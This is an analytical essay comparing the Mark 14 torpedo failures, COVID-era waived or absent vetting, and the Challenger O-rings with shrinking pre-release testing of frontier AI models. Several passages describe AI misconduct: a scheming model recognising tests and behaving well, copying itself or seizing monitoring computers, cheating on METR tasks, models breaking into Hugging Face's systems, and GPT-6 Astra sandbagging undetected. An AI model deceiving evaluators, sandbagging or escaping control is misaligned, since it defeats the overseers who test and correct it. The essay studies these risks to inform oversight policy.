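The Mark 14 ran about 10 feet deeper than its setting, partly because live warheads were heavier than the exercise heads. The designers had also put the pressure sensor in the tapering tail, where water rushing past a moving torpedo lowers the pressure. Low pressure normally means shallow water, so the mechanism steered the torpedo down. The pressure error grows with the square of the speed, so it was (46/33)² ≈ 1.9 times as large at 46 knots as at 33.

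Engineers at the Newport Torpedo Station in Rhode Island missed the error because their depth recorder also relied on water pressure. They had placed it at a point in the test head where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount, so the two instruments gave matching readings. Checking the recorder in a tank of still water did not reveal the error, which appeared only when the torpedo moved. The engineers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which recorded the depth directly, but when the nets and the recorder showed different depths, they trusted the recorder.

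In October 1941 Newport's tests suggested a depth error of four feet, but nobody told the submarine commands. The Bureau informed the whole submarine force only at the end of April 1942, and the figure was still far too low.

American submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat before Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, their commander in the south-west Pacific, tested how deep the torpedoes ran. He had a fishing net strung across Frenchman's Bay at Albany in Western Australia, and on 20 and 21 June 1942 USS *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes through it. They ran an average of 11 feet too deep, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The Bureau of Ordnance rejected the tests and suggested that Lockwood save his scarce torpedoes. On 18 July USS *Saury* fired five more, and all of them ran deep. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau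 acknowledged a 10-foot error.

Deep running had hidden the magnetic exploder's faults. Early in 1942 the Bureau had suggested setting torpedoes to pass 10 feet under the enemy's keel. Because they ran deeper than set, they might pass 20 feet under, where even a perfect exploder could fail to react. Once captains corrected the depth, torpedoes began entering a ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull and exploding up to 50 feet short. The slope of the Earth's magnetic field also varies around the world, and the Navy had done most of its testing at one magnetic latitude. An exploder that worked off Rhode Island could behave quite differently near the equator.

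On 9 April 1943 USS *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. According to Cox, seven exploded early and the attack lightly damaged only one carrier. Captains thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. The Bureau's figure is probably too low because it came from combat reports. An early explosion looked like a hit through a periscope, so a captain could easily have recorded it as one.

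Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, eventually ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic feature, probably on 24 June 1943. Cox, the Naval Submarine League and *The Submarine Review* all give that date, but *Torpedoes* gives 24 July.

The torpedo then depended on its contact mechanism alone. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's course, so a hard collision pressed the pin sideways against its guides. The mechanism had worked in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots, but at the Mark 14's 46.3 knots the forces almost doubled, and a square hit could jam the pin or bend the guides. Premature explosions had partly hidden this fault, because a torpedo that exploded short of the ship never struck it.

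USS *Tinosa* provided the clearest evidence. On 24 July 1943 it fired 15 torpedoes at the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a Japanese tanker of more than 19,000 tons. The Submarine Force Museum, quoting the patrol report, says two of the first four hit and exploded, stopping the ship. Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit then fired at it carefully, one torpedo at a time. The last nine all hit, but none exploded. *Torpedoes* instead reports explosions from both of the first two salvos, and gives 12 claimed hits in all. Daspit took one torpedo back to Hawaii, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it.

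Lockwood, by now in charge of submarines at Pearl Harbor, had three live torpedoes fired at a Hawaiian cliff. One failed to explode, and the Navy took it apart and found the guides bent. His staff also dropped warheads without explosives onto steel plates, and about seven in ten exploders failed when the warheads landed squarely. *Torpedoes* gives the height of the drop as 900 feet, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 90. Ignoring air resistance, a warhead dropped from 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's speed, while one dropped from 900 feet lands at more than 140 knots.

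Glancing hits set off the torpedo more often than square ones, so a textbook attack was more likely to produce a dud than a slightly misaimed one. The Navy told captains to aim for glancing hits while it prepared lighter firing pins. By January 1944 the torpedo was reliable.

### Why the repair took so long

The people who judged the complaints had also designed the torpedo. From 1923 Newport had a monopoly on developing and producing the Navy's torpedoes, and also ran the official tests. When captains reported failures, the Bureau first blamed operator error, since the torpedoes had apparently worked before the war. The Navy removed several captains from command as incompetent or too cautious. Cox thinks some deserved it, but bad torpedoes had made all of them look worse.

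One captain switched off the magnetic exploder on his submarine's first war patrol, 18 months before Nimitz ordered this, and got into considerable trouble. Others did the same without permission and exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. This damaged the evidence about the exploder, because anyone who relied on their reports would have credited it with attacks in which it was switched off.

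Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the exploder, later commanded the submarines in the south-west Pacific, outside Nimitz's authority. He kept the magnetic feature in use until December 1943, according to the Naval Submarine League, or until early 1944, according to *Torpedoes*. Christie was dissatisfied with it, but he feared that if his submarines gave it up too, the Navy would abandon the idea for the rest of the war.

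The Bureau had some excuse. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their shots and others with fewer than 10 per cent, using the same equipment. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. But *Tinosa* had nine in one morning, so the reports must have missed many. The official history uses these figures to explain the Bureau's confidence. Rowland and Boyd, the naval officers who wrote it, admitted that it was "not free of prejudice".

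The German Navy's torpedoes had almost the same faults as Newport's, and its weapons officials responded in much the same way. The navy court-martialled four senior officers. The Japanese tested their torpedoes extensively on real ships and had reliable ones from the start.

### What the war changed

The Navy's release gate for torpedoes had already been weak for 15 years when Pearl Harbor was attacked, because of peacetime thrift, secrecy and a habit of accepting unrealistic tests that sociologists might call normalization of deviance. The Navy did not suspend any torpedo tests because of the attack, so the Mark 14 is not a clear example of emergency suspension and gives premise 3 little support.

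The closest thing to a waiver was the Bureau's advice to Lockwood to save his torpedoes. This was a false economy, although a shortage makes testing look wasteful. At $10,000 each, the three torpedoes fired at the cliff cost about $30,000, while the 800 that submarines had fired in combat by June 1942 cost about $8 million.

The war eventually made the testing rules stricter, which is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. After more than a year and a half of fighting, Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau, ordered as permanent policy that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle. The order came too late for the first two years of patrols.

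The case strongly supports premise 4, at least for the contact fault. If seven in ten square hits fail, the chance that three in a row succeed is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent, so three live shots at a steel plate in the 1930s would almost certainly have revealed the problem. But repeating Newport's existing tests would not have revealed the depth error, because the recorder would have given the same wrong reading every time. An official who insists on testing before release needs to ask whether the test could detect the fault.

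Premise 5 also holds, mainly because the Navy depended on the Mark 14 and had no good replacement for it in its newer submarines. The electric Mark 18 reached the fleet only in May 1943, and it had enough problems that most crews at first preferred the torpedo they knew. Lockwood could not withdraw the Mark 14 while he investigated it, so submarines went on patrol with it for almost two years. An untested AI model could be just as hard to withdraw if a government had come to depend on it.

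### A dud does not deceive

The comparison with AI fails in an important way, because a torpedo cannot deliberately hide a defect. The Mark 14's firing pin jammed against a cliff just as it did against a tanker, so a realistic test was enough to expose the problem. A misaligned model might recognise a test and behave well, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. More realistic tests would help only if the model could not tell them from real use.

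Experience in the field would also reveal less about a scheming AI system than it did about the torpedo. Torpedoes failed in front of crews who had risked their lives to fire them, and captains were complaining within weeks of Pearl Harbor. A scheming AI system could serve its users well for as long as it needed their trust. After 21 months of good service, officials would probably trust it more and might give it more authority.

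The Navy also had time to recover from its mistake. According to Pacific Wrecks, the *Tonan Maru No. 3* survived *Tinosa*'s torpedoes and reached the Japanese base at Truk for repairs, where American aircraft sank it seven months after the attack, in February 1944. If an AI system used that time to copy itself elsewhere or take over the computers that monitored it, its developers might not get another chance to stop it.

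## Automated systems adopted without vetting during COVID-19

In March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, publicly decided to let companies sell a whole class of medical test without prior FDA review. The US Navy never decided to suspend its torpedo tests, so the COVID-19 pandemic is better evidence than the Mark 14 for premise 3, that people in a crisis waive gates instead of tightening them. But many of the automated systems that hospitals and governments adopted in the same months were not subject to any gate that could be waived.

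### A lower standard of evidence

Emergency use authorisation lets the FDA allow an unapproved drug, vaccine, test or device onto the market. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the health secretary must first declare that an emergency, or a significant potential for one, justifies such authorisations. The FDA can then authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. Ordinary drug approval requires substantial evidence that the drug works, normally from controlled trials.

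With each authorisation, the FDA must ensure, as far as practicable, that doctors and patients know the product is unapproved, that patients know they can refuse it, and that someone monitors and reports harm. It must also publish its reasons and review the authorisation periodically, and it can revoke the authorisation if the evidence changes. On 28 March 2020, for example, it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID patients in hospital. It revoked that authorisation 11 weeks later, when trials suggested that the drug didn't help them.

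The law sets no end date for emergency use declarations. The first COVID declaration took effect on 4 February 2020, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, and the agency issued more than 400 authorisations in the next 13 months (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021). The declarations did not depend on the national emergency, which Congress ended in April 2023. In June 2026, the health department announced that they would end on 26 December 2026 for devices and 29 June 2027 for drugs and biological products (Goodwin, *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, 2026).

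The lower standard for devices will therefore have lasted almost seven years. It fits the ratchet better than most of the emergencies that Congress or a president has ended, but it is a fairly mild example because each product still needed its own authorisation and the FDA could revoke any authorisation.

### Seven weeks of unreviewed antibody tests

On 16 March 2020, the FDA announced that companies could sell COVID antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, without an emergency authorisation. Companies had to check the tests themselves, notify the FDA and state on the label that the agency had not reviewed them. This went much further than the emergency law, which accepts weaker evidence but still requires the FDA to review it.

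Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell tests, and by the end of April the number had reached 164, according to Fierce Biotech. Outside evaluations found that many of the tests were inaccurate, and a House of Representatives committee asked the companies for more information (Price, Sachs and colleagues, 2020, *How is regulatory policy influencing the development and marketing of antibody testing*). On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy and required manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten business days. It also published accuracy thresholds, under which a test should detect at least 90 per cent of past infections and give a negative result to at least 95 per cent of people who had not had the virus.

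Even a test that met this standard could easily mislead people when infections were rare. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus. The test correctly identifies 45 of them but also gives false positives to about 48 of the other 950, so just over half of the people who test positive have never been infected. If the test clears only 90 per cent of uninfected people, the false positives rise to 95, or about two-thirds of all positive results. Someone who wrongly believed they were immune might take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

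By February 2021 the FDA had dropped 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign companies on an import inspection list, according to Quartz. Quartz describes the 225 tests as losing their emergency authorisations, but the March policy had let companies sell tests without authorisation. That month Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for devices and diagnostics, called the March policy "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MD+DI reports that they wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have allowed the tests onto the market without review. They also blamed government officials for promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy, according to MedTech Dive.

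This is strong evidence for premises 3 and 4. The FDA waived a real gate because of an emergency, and reviewing the tests' accuracy would have caught many of the inaccurate ones. It is weaker evidence for premise 5, because the FDA restored the gate after seven weeks, long before the emergency ended.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, developed its Deterioration Index before the pandemic. The index estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely a hospital patient is to become critically ill. The software recalculates it every 15 minutes from data such as age, blood pressure and oxygen level.

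By late April 2020, dozens of hospitals were using the index on COVID patients while still trying to establish whether it worked for them. Doctors said they could not wait months or years for a validation process, according to KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020). Epic's press release *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) quoted a doctor who credited the model with "helping save lives". Epic said it had validated the model on more than 16,000 COVID patients but had published no research on it, according to KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*. Eric Topol, director of the Scripps Research Translational Institute, called using the index before validation "pandemic exceptionalism".

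Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that the FDA did not require clearance for much of the software that advises doctors. Hospitals could therefore adopt it without a waiver, and they and the vendor were responsible for vetting it. Reuter's outlet, MedCity News, contacted 80 hospitals in early 2021. Of the 26 that replied, 12 had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. Others refused to, including Duke Health, whose chief officer for data quality doubted that a model suited to last month's conditions would suit next month's.

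Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, expected three times as many patients as it had beds and planned a field hospital in an indoor running track. Two weeks before the field hospital was due to open, managers chose Epic's index to help decide which patients were well enough to go there. The surge never came, so they didn't have to use the index for that purpose, but researchers tested it on patients admitted that spring.

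*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) covers 392 COVID admissions, of which 103 ended in intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. The index had an AUROC of 0.79, meaning that it would score a random patient who deteriorated above a random patient who didn't 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At a high-risk threshold of 68.8, about three-quarters of the patients flagged went on to deteriorate, typically a day later. But the threshold identified only 39 per cent of those who deteriorated, missing about 63 of the 103. A doctor could reasonably treat a high score as a reason to check on a patient, but a low score was poor evidence that the patient was safe.

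Later studies mostly agree. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the index and also got 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic reported. The scores in its three COVID groups were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.63. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023), a study of 13,737 patients, was less positive. It found that the index distinguished acceptably between individual readings but poorly between whole hospital stays, and did worse for some groups, including American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

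Validating the index before use would therefore probably not have kept it out of hospitals. Doctors would have known from the results how much to rely on it, which is useful but isn't what premise 4 requires.

An opinion article published by Brown University (2021) called the hurried rollout a worrying precedent and claimed that hospitals had historically adopted such tools only after rigorous peer review. Epic's model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appears to be a counterexample. Hospitals were already using it before the pandemic, but the earliest independent validation that Patel and colleagues found dates from 2021. The model scored 0.65 across the studies they found, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

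### Hundreds of models and a handful worth using

Researchers also rushed to build new models to diagnose COVID or predict how ill a patient would become. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) tracked these models in a *BMJ* review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which they updated as more appeared. By 7 April 2020 they had found 66, many with near-perfect reported accuracy, and recommended none of them for use.

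The final version, from 2022, covers 606 prognostic models or tests of such models on new patients. Wynants and colleagues rated only 29 of these at low risk of bias, meaning that the reported accuracy was probably about right. They found eight models that performed adequately but still needed further testing.

The most common fault was too little data. The typical new model was built on data from about 400 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome it was supposed to predict. With so few cases, a model can learn chance patterns in one hospital's patients and then fail elsewhere. Despite these problems, developers had released 161 of the 381 new models in a form that doctors could use immediately, such as a web calculator.

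Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,212 papers they found from January to October 2020, they examined 61 in detail (62 in the 2021 journal version) and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. Some researchers had used scans of children as the healthy comparison group, so their models might have learned to tell children from adults instead of detecting COVID. In another paper, the researchers tested their model on what they believed was outside data, but it included the images they had trained on.

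These reviews assessed research papers, and most of the models may never have influenced a patient's treatment. They still show that an official who waived testing in 2020 and chose one of the 66 early models for its reported accuracy of 98 per cent would almost certainly have chosen a bad one.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England. Ofqual, the exam regulator, still had to produce grades for A-levels, which largely determine university places. It asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the estimates to be generous, so for most classes its algorithm used the rankings but not the estimates.

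The algorithm started with the distribution of the school's grades in the subject over the previous three years. It adjusted this distribution if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then handed out the grades in order of rank. If about a tenth of the school's chemistry pupils usually got the top grade, the top two in a class of 20 would get it. At a school where nobody had got the top grade in three years, even an exceptional pupil had little chance of getting it. In very small classes, where past results were a poor guide, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates instead. This favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes.

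Ofqual had tested the method on pupils from 2019, but teachers had never ranked those pupils, so Ofqual ranked them by their real exam results. This gave the algorithm a perfect ranking, which no teacher could supply in 2020, so the test could not show how much harm a bad ranking would do, much as the Navy's depth recorder could not show that its torpedoes ran deep.

Ofqual had warnings about its model. In April, the Royal Statistical Society proposed two statisticians to advise Ofqual, but they did not take part because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society considered too restrictive. In July, a parliamentary committee raised concerns about the model's fairness and asked Ofqual to publish more about it. Scotland had used a similar system and abandoned it on 11 August after a week of protest.

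England published its results two days later anyway. The algorithm had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades and raised 2.2 per cent. Pupils protested, and on 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual gave every pupil the teacher's grade unless the algorithm's was higher. The share of top grades (A* or A) rose from 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent, so Ofqual had been right that teachers would be generous. But Ofqual had not needed any outside body's approval before using the algorithm on a whole year group.

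### Looser rules for health software

The FDA also relaxed its rules for some digital health products. In spring 2020 it said it would not object if companies sold certain low-risk apps for psychiatric conditions, such as depression and insomnia, without the usual clearance. It made similar allowances for devices that monitor patients at home and some software that analyses medical images.

Some of these products had good supporting evidence. Akili had tested its video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in a randomised trial before using the policy to release it in April 2020. The FDA authorised the game through its normal process that June.

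In January 2021, in the last days of President Trump's first term, the health department proposed permanently exempting 83 types of device from premarket review, including AI software that helps radiologists find urgent cases. The department relied heavily on the small number of reported injuries. This is weak evidence that diagnostic software is safe, because patients may never learn that a program misread their scans. The Biden administration dropped the proposal three months later.

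In March 2023 the FDA published a plan for winding down the temporary policies. Companies that wanted to keep selling products covered by the psychiatric policy generally had to apply for normal clearance by that November. The agency kept much of its flexibility for home monitoring, however, and issued a lasting policy in October 2023. Home monitoring was a fairly low-risk use, and regulators had been able to watch it for three years.

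### What speed bought

Delay also causes deaths, and the COVID vaccines are the clearest example of early authorisation preventing them. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and gave it full approval on 23 August 2021. Galvani, Moghadas and Schneider, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, estimated that vaccination had prevented about 279,000 American deaths by the end of June 2021. All of those vaccinations took place under emergency authorisation, so most of the people they saved would probably have died if the FDA had insisted on full approval.

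But the FDA still required a trial that could have shown the vaccine didn't work. In Pfizer's randomised trial of more than 43,000 participants, 162 people who received a placebo and 8 who received the vaccine fell ill with COVID, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or about 95 per cent. Despite resistance from the White House, the agency had also asked vaccine companies to follow half their participants for at least two months after the last dose. The emergency did shorten the follow-up and postpone some of the paperwork.

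A gate can also do serious harm when officials apply it too strictly. American laboratories could usually develop and run their own diagnostic tests without FDA review. Once the health secretary declared an emergency in February 2020, they needed authorisation for COVID tests, just as the government's own test kits were failing. The FDA relaxed the requirement only on 29 February. FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* blames the early shortage of tests on the agency's approach to laboratories. The blog belongs to a law firm that represents companies the FDA regulates, but its complaint is reasonable. Gibbs, Cato and Schlanger (2020), in *New FDA Policy Significantly Limits Serological Testing*, made a similar objection in April, when the FDA began to tighten its antibody rules, but that objection looks weak in hindsight.

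According to the same article, the FDA had authorised more than 30 molecular tests, which detect the virus itself, by mid-April. This suggests the agency could have reviewed antibody tests quickly too. Hospitals could also test software during the emergency. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, planned a trial of four to six weeks in which doctors would receive its model's alerts for only half the patients.

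### Who noticed, and how soon

| Case | Did a gate exist? | Did anyone formally waive it? | Who noticed the problem? | How quickly did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody tests | Yes, FDA review | Yes | Outside evaluators, Congress and the FDA | Seven weeks |
| Epic index | No legal gate for much of this software | No | University researchers | Hospitals kept using it |
| Published COVID models | Only journals' and hospitals' own checks | No | Academic reviewers | No single rollout to reverse |
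| England's exam algorithm | No outside approval | No | Statisticians and MPs beforehand, then pupils | Four days |
| Psychiatric apps | Yes, FDA clearance | Yes | No prominent failure | About three and a half years |

Officials formally waived a gate in only two of these five cases. The speed of the reversals seems to have depended less on whether there had been a waiver than on how easily people could see the mistake. Hundreds of thousands of teenagers received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Laboratories could check an antibody test against blood samples from people whose infection history they knew. The Epic index's errors were much harder to see. Most of the hospitals in Reuter's survey did not tell patients when a model had played a part in their care, and a patient who deteriorated without a warning had no way of knowing that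 the software had missed it.

A misaligned frontier model in internal use would resemble the Epic index more than the exam algorithm, because few people outside the company would know what it was doing. Officials who waived its tests might have no evidence comparable to failed blood samples or angry pupils to reveal their mistake within weeks.

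## Gradual erosion of testing compared with sudden suspension

Gradual erosion is the main rival to the argument from emergency as an explanation for missing tests. Small exceptions add up without any emergency. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance, and her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of it, based on NASA's launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. An organisation departs from its own standard, no disaster follows, and its staff come to see the departure as acceptable. They then judge the next departure against this looser standard.

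### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, found that the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did not accept what the early tests implied, and that NASA rejected its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable.

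In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in a booster joint by 0.053 inches. The shuttle landed safely and NASA kept flying. A year later, NASA conceded that the backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but in March 1983 it waived that requirement for the joint.

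The original design allowed for no O-ring erosion, but by early 1984 NASA and Thiokol accepted some erosion as within a safety margin. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held pressure in the laboratory. NASA concluded that erosion was no reason to delay a launch.

In January 1985, on the coldest shuttle launch so far, the booster joints were at about 53°F and gas blew past primary O-rings. Thiokol called this undesirable but acceptable. That April, a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and gas reached the backup ring. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it before every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last. In a memo that summer, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, the Thiokol engineer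 Roger Boisjoly warned that without immediate action they risked losing a flight and the launch pad.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They expected the booster joints to be below 30°F and advised against any launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature they had experience with. NASA's managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, since gas had also blown past an O-ring at 75°F. During a break requested by Thiokol's managers, one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. The managers then withdrew the recommendation, although the engineers still opposed the launch.

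Before a flight, contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was safe. Boisjoly later testified that for the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. They did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, although the full set of flights offered better evidence. When investigators later included the undamaged flights, they found damage on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds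 after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

### Drift or pressure?

After the disaster, news reports focused on managers who had supposedly broken the rules. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that their actions were completely consistent with NASA's rules. In her account, engineers and managers had together developed a view of the joint that let them carry on as if nothing was wrong.

The main criticism of this account is that it understates the role of pressure and personal responsibility. Boisjoly did not regard the damage as normal, and he described Thiokol's general manager, Jerry Mason, as pressing for the launch. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to inform senior officials.

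Each account seems right about a different stage. Normalization explains well why NASA kept flying from 1981 to 1985, when each decision looked like a small extension of the last. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers received a clear warning and overruled it, which is closer to the 6–4 committee vote in *AI 2027*. Two of the earlier steps were also formal waivers, although no emergency prompted them.

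### Telling the two apart from outside

An emergency suspension of testing produces a declaration that names the authority behind it and, if well drafted, sets an end date. No single document records gradual erosion, so an outsider has to compare many small ones to find out whether testers had fewer days than last time, whether the company has narrowed its definition of a new model, whether the safety report came out late, and whether last year's danger threshold still applies.

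These signs can have innocent explanations. Evaluators may need less time because they have automated their work, or because the model differs little from one they already know.

A test can also become inadequate as models improve, even if nobody weakens it. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) argues that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks and government institutes have multiplied but are not keeping pace with deployment. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Another week of the same test would probably not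 have produced a reliable estimate.

### Months, weeks and days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023 (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester called this reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The real fall in testing time was probably less dramatic. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but did not state how long they had access. METR had about three weeks to test o3. The table combines miclchen's figures with those that companies gave the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that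 campaigns on AI risk, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time for outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR: about 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days; longest access for any tester: 2–3 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week |
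| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute: 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute: 3 working days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Longest access: 3–5 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Longest access: 2–3 weeks |

OpenAI's figures were lowest in late 2024 and early 2025, then recovered to about three weeks, so they do not show a steady decline. Google's longest period shrank, and Anthropic's were short throughout. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Of the models in the table, only Gemini 2.5 Pro might have met that standard.

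A testing period can be so short that an evaluator gives no assessment. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the model's release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic released the model on schedule without anyone having to waive a requirement.

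In July 2026 some testers were still getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it first, and did not explain why. It was the first major model a company had kept from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

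Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions in its cyber tests only weeks earlier, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. The timing looks bad but does not establish a motive. The new model still had some outside testing, since comparable American organisations had access and Anthropic reports that METR tested Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model.

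Other changes in 2026 made testing stronger. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could read the model's raw reasoning and learned about incidents inside OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published, although METR says they did not change its conclusions. Meta disclosed no outside testing of Llama 4, but outside testers finished testing its successor, Muse Spark, before most Meta employees could use it.

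OpenAI's outside testers, by contrast, finished their work on both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun. This check had come too late from the start, so there was little to erode. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). However, these are the company's own tests, not those of outside testers.

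### Late reports and narrower definitions

Lapses in safety reporting were most visible in 2025. Google published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March, and xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. That explanation may have been reasonable, but it shows how a company can avoid a requirement by deciding which models it covers.

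In 2026, Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it and had not mentioned them in the model's summary report. Google did not count 3.1 Pro as a new flagship model under its safety framework. The changes may have been harmless, but a long series of models could each be too similar to the last to count as new.

Reporting has since improved in some respects, and California's SB 53 now forbids large developers from publishing these reports late. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on the day of release and later published a list of corrections, including a clarification that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

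### Does Vaughan's idea fit AI?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison discussed in December 2025. Rehberger argues that companies treat unreliable model outputs as if they were safe, and Willison worries that few people will care until an attack causes conspicuous economic harm. The idea fits the way people use AI agents well, since someone who lets an agent act unsupervised a hundred times without trouble may well stop checking. However, Rehberger writes about trust in outputs, which is somewhat different from release testing.

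The shifting baseline has a counterpart in release testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its safety case partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to assess one model, but over many releases it could hide a large change. If a company accepted a 10 per cent increase in risk each time, ten releases would multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, although no single increase looked alarming. Comparing each model with a fixed standard would reveal the cumulative increase.

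OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is a closer parallel to the O-rings. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to. The company acknowledged the warning, reviewed it and released the model. But it also published the finding and extended its monitoring to outside users, whereas NASA's managers played down the joint problems in briefings.

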